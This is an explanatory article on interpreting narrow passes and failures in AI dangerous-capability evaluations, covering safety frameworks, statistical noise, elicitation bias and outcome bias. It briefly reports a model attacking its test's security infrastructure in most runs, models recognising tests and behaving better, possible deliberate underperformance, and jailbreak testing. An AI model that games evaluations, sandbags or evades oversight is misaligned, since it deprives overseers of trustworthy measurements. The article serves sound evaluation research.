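# How AI developers and regulators should respond when a safety evaluation passes or fails by a narrow margin

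## What does it mean to pass or fail a safety evaluation by a narrow margin?

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on their models before release, and often during training. These evaluations test whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as help to make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. A model that stays below a certain threshold can be released with ordinary protections, while one that crosses it needs stronger protections and may have to be released later. A narrow pass or failure is a result just on the safe or unsafe side of that threshold. The two results provide nearly the same evidence about the model, but they can lead to very different decisions. The problem became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first placed one of its models at the highest danger level it had defined.

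Unlike in a school exam, a high score in a dangerous-capability evaluation counts as a failure, because it means that the model can do the dangerous thing. Failing leads to extra safeguards or a delay, but the developer does not have to scrap the model.

### Where the lines come from

Most of the lines between passing and failing come from frontier safety frameworks, in which a company states which abilities it will test for, what level it considers dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had written one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and California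 had passed a law that would require large developers to publish one.

Nine of those twelve frameworks define capability thresholds, meaning levels of real-world ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds are usually described in words, but tests produce numbers, so somebody has to choose a cutoff score for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Companies differ in how openly they do this. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave more flexibility while the science is still developing.

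### From a score to a consequence

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Nobody can safely measure that directly, so the company's staff run early warning evaluations, which are tests built around particular threat scenarios. They try to give the model the software tools and computing time it would have in real use. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

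Google DeepMind uses the results to judge whether a model has reached an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level so that a model does not pass that level unnoticed between rounds of testing. A cutoff score would apply at the alert threshold, but the framework gives no numbers for it, and staff may also draw on expert opinion. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

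A finding that the model has reached the critical level leads to much more. For the weapons threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a higher standard of security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also requires a safety case, which is an argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, laid out so that others can assess it. An internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before the model goes to outside users, though the company may clear some small trusted groups sooner.

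If the assessment indicates that a model has reached neither a critical level nor one of the lower "tracked" levels that Google DeepMind added in April, the company deems the model an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

### Why a small gap in score becomes a large gap in action

Suppose that a developer gives a model 20 tasks and sets the cutoff at ten. A set that small is realistic: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an in-house test built on 20 security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Suppose also that dangerous models solve each task with probability 0.55 and safe ones with probability 0.45, independently from task to task, and that before the test the developer thought the two kinds equally likely. The probability that a model is dangerous, once it has solved *k* of the 20 tasks, is then

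$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + (0.45/0.55)^{2k-20}}$$

This climbs smoothly, from 2% for a model that solves nothing to 40% at nine tasks, 50% at ten and 98% at twenty. The developer's response does not climb at all until the tenth task, and then it arrives in one piece. A model with nine solved tasks gets the same treatment as a model with none, though it is about twenty times as likely to be dangerous, and quite different treatment from a model with ten. The size of the jump depends only on how much the developer has attached to the cutoff. (Some of a one-task gap will also be luck, since the same model can score differently when it takes the same test again.)

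Developers still use cutoffs, partly because some decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, are yes-or-no. Setting a cutoff in advance also leaves less room for argument once the result is in and a launch date is near.

### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

Developers set thresholds for more than dangerous abilities, and a high score can be good or bad for safety, depending on the test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got the worst possible result for safety on ExploitBench by scoring 100%. ExploitBench is a capability test that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

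Behaviour tests measure whether a model tends to behave in ways it could avoid, such as lying, cheating or exceeding its instructions. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and measured how often they tried to attack the security infrastructure around the test instead of solving the task, so a lower score is safer. The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

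Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to get past them. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI reported that on a set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The capability result determines how strong the safeguards have to be, and the safeguard tests help determine whether the safeguards are strong enough. Astra failed its capability evaluation but still reached the public because OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. A model's behaviour can also hold it back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model acts as its developers intend and can block it from internal use.

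The reasons to doubt a close result differ between capability tests and behaviour tests. On a capability test, success is strong evidence of ability unless the answers leaked into the training data, but a poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out. On a behaviour test, the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards published with the model, warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

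Attackers can try repeatedly to get past a safeguard, so one OpenAI test gives an automated attacker *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model resists all of them. If a safeguard stops each attempt independently with probability *p*, it survives all of them with probability $p^n$. When *p* is 99%, it survives a hundred attempts 37% of the time, and when *p* is 98%, only 13% of the time. A difference of one percentage point near 100% is therefore a real difference in protection, provided the test is precise enough to detect it.

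### Missed dangers and false alarms

A model that narrowly passes may still be dangerous (a missed danger), and one that narrowly fails may be safe (a false alarm). The developer cannot tell from the score alone whether either error has occurred.

A false alarm and a missed danger cause different harms. After a false alarm, a company delays a harmless model or adds restrictions that get in the way of honest users. Such restrictions are a nuisance even when the alarm is genuine. OpenAI, for example, expected Astra's checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. After a missed danger, a company releases a capable model with weak protection. If the model's weights have leaked or the developer has published them, anyone with a copy may be able to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

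Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the 20-task example, a cutoff of ten misses about 25% of dangerous models and falsely flags 41% of safe ones. Lowering the cutoff to eight reduces the share of dangerous models missed to about 6% but increases the share of safe models flagged to 75%. Reducing both errors requires a better test or more testing.

### Ruled out, not ruled out, and shown

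A model either meets a given capability threshold or does not, but testers may be able to show that it has the ability, rule the ability out, or do neither. In the third case, the ability is "not ruled out", which describes what the testing has established.

Suppose the cutoff for a dangerous ability is 50%. If testing places a model's true score between 20% and 30%, the ability is ruled out, at least as far as that test can rule it out. A range of 70% to 80% shows that the model has the ability. A range of 45% to 55% doesn't settle whether the model has it, so a measured score of 49% isn't enough to call the model safe, nor is 51% enough to call it dangerous.

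OpenAI reached all three kinds of finding about cybersecurity within a few months. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical. Then, on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Once it could not rule this out, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new controls. It did so before concluding on 1 September, after further tests, that Astra met the threshold.

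A pass-or-fail rule has to count "not ruled out" as one or the other, and that choice determines who carries the burden of proof. From October 2024 until a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, so an open question counted against the model. Google DeepMind mostly relies on its alert threshold to catch borderline models. However, one of its newer tracked levels, for stealth and situational awareness, applies when the company "cannot rule out" that, without additional safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Stealth and situational awareness are roughly a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the details of its own deployment.

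These rules change often. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It still judged Astra by the existing thresholds in September. Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed cutoffs. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and it commits to publishing its own reasoning in regular risk reports.

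Close calls can occur even when a threshold isn't based on test scores. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, where automation is a plausible cause. A measured speed-up of 1.9 times would fall just short. Anthropic has revised that definition twice since the February rewrite and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

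## How much of a narrow result is noise?

The score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is an estimate of how often a model would succeed across all tasks of a certain kind, based on the limited number of tasks and attempts that testers have time for. On a test with 100 independent questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about five percentage points, so a result one point from the cutoff is weak evidence about which side the model belongs on. Chance enters through the choice of questions, the model's answers, the software and hardware that run the test, and the grading. Other errors shift every run in the same direction and can matter more than the noise.

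### The choice of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that testers could have asked. A capability threshold concerns the whole pool, since a developer wants to know about real computer networks and not just the practice machines it happened to set up. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give, is

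$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For scores near 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points on a test with 20 questions, such as OpenAI's V8 test, 5 points with 100 questions, and 0.7 points with 5,000. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, so a score of 49% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 59%. Narrowing that range to one point on either side would take about 9,600 questions.

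Testers choose dangerous tasks they can build, grade and run safely, rather than drawing them at random. These tasks may be easier or harder than the ones a real attacker would face. The formula therefore gives the error under favourable assumptions.

Part of the error cancels when a developer compares two models on the same questions, because both models get the same mix of easy and hard ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions in popular tests. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two models on 100 questions falls from about 7 percentage points to 5. This helps a developer decide whether a new model is more capable than one it has already judged safe, but not whether either model is above or below a fixed cutoff.

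### Related questions

Many tests contain groups of similar questions, such as several about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get all of them wrong, so five related questions provide less information than five separate ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i d_j}$$

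Here $d_i$ is the score on question *i* minus the average score on the whole test. The added term multiplies these differences for every pair of questions in the same group and sums the results. The product is positive when the model got both questions right or both wrong, so the standard error grows when questions in the same group tend to have the same result. If they always had the same result, 100 questions in 20 groups of five would provide only as much information as 20 independent questions, and the standard error would be 11 points instead of 5.

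Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled, so its 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

Tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, can have the same problem within a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 office jobs in ordinary business software and graded each job with a list of weighted checks. In one job, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a customer under a person's name instead of the company's. The check for the customer record was worth one point out of 33, but the model lost ten points because later checks on invoices and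 payments searched for the company and found no match.

All 20 flaws in OpenAI's V8 test are in one piece of software. If the test is meant to measure a model's ability to attack software in general, the flaws are closer to one large group than to 20 independent questions.

### Chance in the model's answers

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. The same model can therefore solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Miller separates this from the luck of the question draw by dividing the variance of a test score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

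$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first part, Var(*x*), measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. The second is the variance in the model's answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. Miller gives an example where difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never solves to questions it always solves. The first part is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so chance in the answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance. On a test with 100 questions, the total standard error is 5 points. Asking each question many times would reduce it toward 2.9 points but not below, because the questions would still be the same 100.

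This also means that rerunning a test shows only part of its error. Every run uses the same sample of questions, so the scores can agree closely and still be some way from the true score.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used programming test that asks agents to fix 500 real software problems. The researchers tested three models with two sets of agent software and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Two runs picked at random would typically differ by only one or two points, judging by the standard deviations, which were between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

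Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over repeated runs in one setup, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula for independent questions gives a total standard error of 1.9 points for a single run at that score. About half of the variance therefore came from randomness in the model's answers. The rest came from the choice of tasks, which adds an error of about 1.3 points that rerunning the same tasks would not reduce.

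Scores on a single long task can vary far more. Shi and colleagues ran Qwen 3.6 Plus three times on the same expense claim and gave it partial credit of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.679 on one attempt at a staff grievance case and zero on another. The testers reset the software to the same state each time, so the differences came from the agents' choices. An early choice, such as which application to open first, can leave an agent with too few steps to recover. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions.

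Swings in individual task scores mostly average out over a whole test. A drop from 0.80 to 0.10 on one of 106 tasks lowers the overall score by less than one percentage point. These swings matter much more when an evaluation has only a few long tasks.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from inconsistency on the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search-equipped models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on an easier one. About 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results on the hardest level therefore came from inconsistency between attempts at the same question.

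If each question is marked right or wrong, two models that both score 73% on the same number of independent questions have the same standard error, whatever their intraclass correlations. A low correlation therefore doesn't make the overall score from one run noisier than usual. The correlation shows how much of that error repeated attempts could remove. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error that counts every repeated attempt as an independent question, which Miller warns against. For 64 attempts at each of 100 questions with evenly spread difficulty, the formula gives an error of 0.6 points, but the true error is 2.9 points.

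Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found similar inconsistency in scientific work. They gave agents four tasks from astrophysics and genomics, testing each task in 432 configurations with five runs per configuration. In 42% of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some of the five runs and ran out of time in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Scores varied less in configurations with higher averages, so a weak agent's results are particularly hard to interpret.

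### Software, hardware and graders

Testers can make a model always choose the most likely next token by setting its "temperature" to zero. In principle, this makes its answers repeatable, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero did not reduce the variance between runs for any of the models they tested, and sometimes increased it. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work and which other requests they process at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and over a long task that change can lead to larger differences.

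Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability the test is meant to measure. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 31.4% of the programming tasks at its normal setting and 20.4% at zero. Testing at zero would have understated the model's ability by 11 points without making the result steadier.

Agents also depend on websites, servers and other programs, any of which may be slow or unavailable. When that disrupts an attempt, the testers have to decide how to count it. Mustahsan and colleagues gave each attempt 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer. Wiedmann and colleagues left unfinished runs unscored and reported how many there were. Near a cutoff, that choice can change the result. If a model solves 49 of 100 tasks and fails 49, and a server crashes during the last two, its score is 49% if the crashes count as failures and 50% if they are excluded.

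Graders also make mistakes, whether the test matches answers against expected text or uses a second AI model as the judge. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, lists AI judges as a significant source of uncertainty in their own right. Random grading mistakes add noise, but a consistently strict grader lowers the score. If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, a model that solves 52% of tasks will score 49.4% on average, and more runs will not correct the error.

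### Ten attempts at one network

Cyber evaluations often use a "range", a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. Each attempt is long and expensive, so testers make few. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports how many attempts succeeded, so readers can calculate the uncertainty.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and for a later version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second cyber range, Cooling Tower. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range with no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’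 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts for that range. The last column below shows a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, calculated from exact binomial probabilities. The simple formula doesn't work here because it gives a standard error of zero when every attempt succeeds.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
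| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Mythos Preview's rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be noise. If the two versions were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded between them, chance would produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time. Yet a cutoff at five successes out of ten would have put the two versions on opposite sides. Cooling Tower, which the April version could not complete, is better evidence of improvement.

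A count of complete successes can also hide how close a model came. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result leaves little doubt that it can break into Zero Energy under the test's conditions. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, and OpenAI's threshold for Critical capability concerns many well-protected systems. More attempts at that network would provide little evidence about whether the model could break into the others.

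### Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging over more runs reduces noise, which raises some scores and lowers others, but it doesn't correct a bias that shifts every score the same way. For example, AISI found a setup error in Zero Energy that gave the models extra starting access, and a thousand further runs with that error would have given them the same advantage.

In capability tests, the most common worry is bias in the other direction, from weak elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The set has six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Repeating the sixth task under the limit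 would have made the estimate more precise but would not have removed the bias.

A limit on computing time affects the longest tasks most, and those may be the most relevant to severe harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an AISI study of 289 programming and cyber tasks in which the tokens an agent needed rose steeply with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running an attack to see whether it succeeded. On a medical test without such feedback, the models stopped improving within the standard limit.

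Plotting the score against the computing budget can reveal this bias. If the score levels off, more computing probably won't raise it, but a score still rising at the limit is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed.

Computing is only one part of elicitation. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told their agents, from nothing beyond the task itself to a full recipe for doing it. This changed the average score by about 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between identical runs, and on every task it mattered more than the size of the model. A real attacker may not have a full recipe, however. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information. A test setup that worked very well for one model may therefore work poorly for the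 next, and a developer that reuses it can underestimate the new model.

The result also depends on how many attempts count as one try. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, 34.4% is too low an estimate of the attacker's chance of success, however precisely the testers measured it.

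A model that recognises a test can also bias the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of test runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. It will misbehave in only 1% of test runs, and more runs will tend to bring the estimate closer to 1% rather than the true 5%. On a capability test, a model that recognises the situation could fail on purpose and look less capable than it is. To find either problem, testers have to change the conditions, for example by making the test harder to tell apart from real use.

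### What scores of 40, 49 and 51 establish

Suppose the earlier 20-task test had 100 independent questions instead. Dangerous models still have a true success rate of 55% and safe ones 45%, and the developer still starts from even odds, so the formula is the same except that $2k-100$ replaces $2k-20$.

With a cutoff at 50, a score of 49 passes but still leaves a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, while a score of 51 fails and leaves a 60% chance. A score of 40 also passes, but it leaves only about a 2% chance.

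Real models can have any success rate, not just one of two, but the conclusion hardly changes if the developer starts out treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the true rate is above 50% is then 42% after a score of 49, 58% after 51, and again about 2% after 40.

Near the cutoff, the test adds so little evidence that the developer's view of the model still depends mostly on what it believed beforehand. If it had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, a score of 49 would lower that to 7%, a score of 50 would leave it unchanged, and a score of 51 would raise it to 14%.

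In the earlier example with 20 tasks, a score one task below the middle also left a 40% chance that the model was dangerous. A longer test makes results one question from the middle rarer, but no more informative. A dangerous model would score within one question of the middle about 45% of the time on the 20-task test, and 14% of the time on this one.

All of these figures assume independent questions and good elicitation. The table below shows how the probability of danger, starting from even odds, changes if either assumption fails. In the first case, related questions triple the standard error, as they did on DROP. In the second, weak elicitation lowers every model's true success rate on the test by five points without the developer realising it.

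| Score out of 100 | Independent questions, full elicitation | Related questions | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 39% | 12% |
| 49 | 40% | 49% | 84% |
| 51 | 60% | 51% | 92% |

When the questions are strongly related, even a score of 40, which looks like a comfortable pass, is no longer much evidence that the model is safe. Weak elicitation has the largest effect on the narrow pass, turning a score of 49 from weak evidence of safety into fairly strong evidence of danger. A model that scores 49 on a weakly elicited test is more likely to be dangerous than one that scores 51 on a well-elicited test, even though only the score of 51 would trigger extra safeguards.

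## Do people and organisations overreact to narrow losses and ignore narrow wins?

Scores of 49 and 51 are nearly the same evidence, so people should think almost the same about both models. Research on sports coaches, learner drivers and engineers suggests that they often don't. Coaches change their plans more after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when luck decided the game, and people who manage hazards tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. The evidence on lucky escapes is more relevant to AI evaluations, because some of it comes from spaceflight and aviation, where organisations also have to judge rare and severe dangers.

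### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by whether it made sense given what people knew at the time. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named it in 1988. Their students rated a risky medical decision as better justified when the outcome was good, even though the stated risks were the same. The bias also affects what people do next. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2011), Lefgren, Platt and Price describe an experiment in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most picked the better one. Of those, 23% switched to the worse investment after a bad return, compared with 2% after a good return.

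Outcomes often carry information, and a basketball coach who loses by 30 points has good reason to rethink. To separate bias from learning, researchers use a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a dividing line. They plot how often coaches change something after each margin of victory or defeat. If coaches respond only to how well the team played, the curve passes through zero without a break. A jump at zero means that coaches also give weight to the win or loss itself. The method works only if chance decides which side of the line close cases fall on, so it would fail for test scores that somebody had adjusted to clear a cutoff. It also can't show whether coaches do too much after narrow losses, too little after narrow wins, or both.

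Lefgren and colleagues describe the bias as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. A coach starts with some odds that the current plan is the right one, and the margin of the latest game should raise or lower them. A biased coach then counts the result a second time, multiplying the odds by a factor $\theta$ after a win and dividing them by $\theta$ after a loss:

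$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{P(\text{margin} \mid \text{right plan})}{P(\text{margin} \mid \text{wrong plan})} \times \begin{cases} \theta & \text{after a win} \\ 1/\theta & \text{after a loss} \end{cases}$$

When $\theta$ is 1, there is no bias. (The full model also allows for the right plan to change between games.)

In the earlier 100-question example, the model had a 40% chance of being dangerous after a score of 49 and a 60% chance after a score of 51. If the developer had this bias and $\theta$ were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, it would put the chance at 25% after the narrow pass and 75% after the narrow failure, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 50. The bias does the most harm close to the cutoff. After a score of 40, it would only lower the estimate from about 2% to 1%.

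### American football and basketball

In their 2011 paper, Lefgren and colleagues looked for the bias in 5,661 games from 25 seasons of the National Football League. When the margin was six points or fewer, the winner was only 1.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win its next game, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet coaches stuck more closely to their strategy after a narrow win than after a narrow loss. The researchers measured strategy by the share of attacking plays in which the team tried to pass the ball instead of running with it. If a team had passed ten percentage points more often than average in one game, it passed about 2.5 points more than average in the next after a narrow win, but about 1.5 points more after a narrow loss.

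Coaches also reacted to results that should not have changed their minds. They responded about as much to the part of the margin that the betting market had predicted as to the part it had not. After close games, they were about as likely to rethink their attack when their defence had let in an extra touchdown as when their attack had scored one fewer.

However, a team that is behind tends to pass more to catch up, so the share of passes in a lost game may be a poorer guide to what the coach had planned. This could explain some of the difference between winners and losers.

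Basketball avoids this problem because a coach picks the five starting players before the game begins. The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015) used more than 20,000 National Basketball Association (NBA) games to check whether coaches changed the starting line-up for the next game. As Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before or after. Coaches still made more changes after losing. They even reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, which a coach can do almost nothing about. If the opponents scored 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up.

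The economists and their university describe the main effect in two ways that don't obviously match. According to BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, a gap of about eight percentage points. Price writes that coaches were "17 percent more likely" to change it after a close loss. This is probably a relative increase, from a quarter to about 29%, since an increase of 17 percentage points would give 42%, well above a third. The jump at the boundary between winning and losing would then be about four percentage points. The larger gap may come from a looser definition of "narrow", since a coach who loses by several points has slightly more reason to make changes.

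The economists also estimated that hasty changes made each team lose about one more game per 82-game season. This is the best evidence that coaches overreact to losses and aren't merely complacent after wins. But the estimate depends on a model of how the teams would have done without those changes, and the effect is small.

*Replication* (Meier, Flepp and Franck, 2023) found the jump again in the NBA, and also in the top women's league, college basketball and the NFL. Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, puts the effect at "about 4%", which would fit the estimate above if it means percentage points. Meier and colleagues concluded that the bias was robust but had weakened over time, though in the journal version they limited that decline to "some instances". One explanation for the decline is that coaches now have more data and better analysis, which would make the final score a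 smaller part of what they know about their team.

### Luck and pressure

Comparing narrow losses with narrow wins can't separate the effect of bad luck from that of good luck. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, measured the two separately in Europe's five biggest football leagues. They measured luck by counting injuries to key players on opposing teams, so a manager whose opponents had unusually few injuries had bad luck. Clubs were more likely to dismiss unlucky managers, particularly when the team was below its preseason target. Luck affected dismissals more under this pressure, and bad luck accounted for most of the increase. In football, at least, pressure seems to increase overreaction to bad results more than complacency about good ones.

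Good luck also affects decisions. In *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, Yashiki (2025) studied 15,703 long hits in Major League Baseball that came down within 20 feet of the outfield wall, where a small difference in distance separates a home run from a catch. Players who got the home run had similar earlier records to those whose hits fell short, but were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game. They kept some advantage for at least ten games. More experienced managers showed less of this bias.

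Overreacting to a bad result can also make the response look more effective than it was. In *For What It's Worth*, van Ours (2025) found that football clubs replaced managers in response to recent results and gave little weight to the quality of the chances their teams had created and allowed. After clubs replaced a manager whose team had been underperforming, results improved by 0.24 to 0.42 points per match, depending on the league. Van Ours attributes this improvement to regression to the mean, because clubs acted after an unusually bad run and an average run was likely to follow anyway. An AI developer that modifies a model after a narrow failure could likewise be wrong to give the modification all the credit for a better score.

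Van Ours also suggests that clubs might behave this way knowingly, because they have to satisfy stakeholders who may look only at results. A board could understand that its manager was unlucky and still find it easier to dismiss him. An AI company may have a similar reason to take a crossed threshold more seriously than a nearly crossed one, because outsiders are more likely to ask about a crossed one.

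The closest match to a safety evaluation is a study of a test with a cutoff. Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome bias in self-evaluations*, compared learner drivers in Switzerland who narrowly passed their theory exam with those who narrowly failed it. Those who narrowly passed were significantly less likely to pass the practical exam several months later. Examiners also objected more often to the on-the-spot decisions of candidates who had passed theory at the first attempt. The researchers think these candidates prepared less because they took the pass as proof that they were good enough.

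A simpler explanation for part of this is that candidates who fail have to study for the theory exam again, which could make them better drivers even if nobody misjudged anything. Either way, candidates who narrowly passed ended up worse prepared than those who narrowly failed. The same could happen with AI models if only a failure leads to further testing and stronger safeguards.

### Near misses

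A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Like a success, it does no harm, but it is evidence of danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people pay attention to the lack of harm or to the danger. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions on a space mission had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, and lower ratings after a failure.

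This experiment includes a clean success for comparison, which the coaching studies lack. If participants had taken the near miss as a warning, they would have rated its manager below the manager of the clean success. They seem to have noticed only that the mission succeeded.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide how much risk of wheel damage to accept. All participants saw the same failure data, but one group also learned about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and took more risks. Feeling safer after an escape can be reasonable, because a machine that survives many hazards may be sturdier than its designers thought, but it is a mistake when luck explains the escape just as well.

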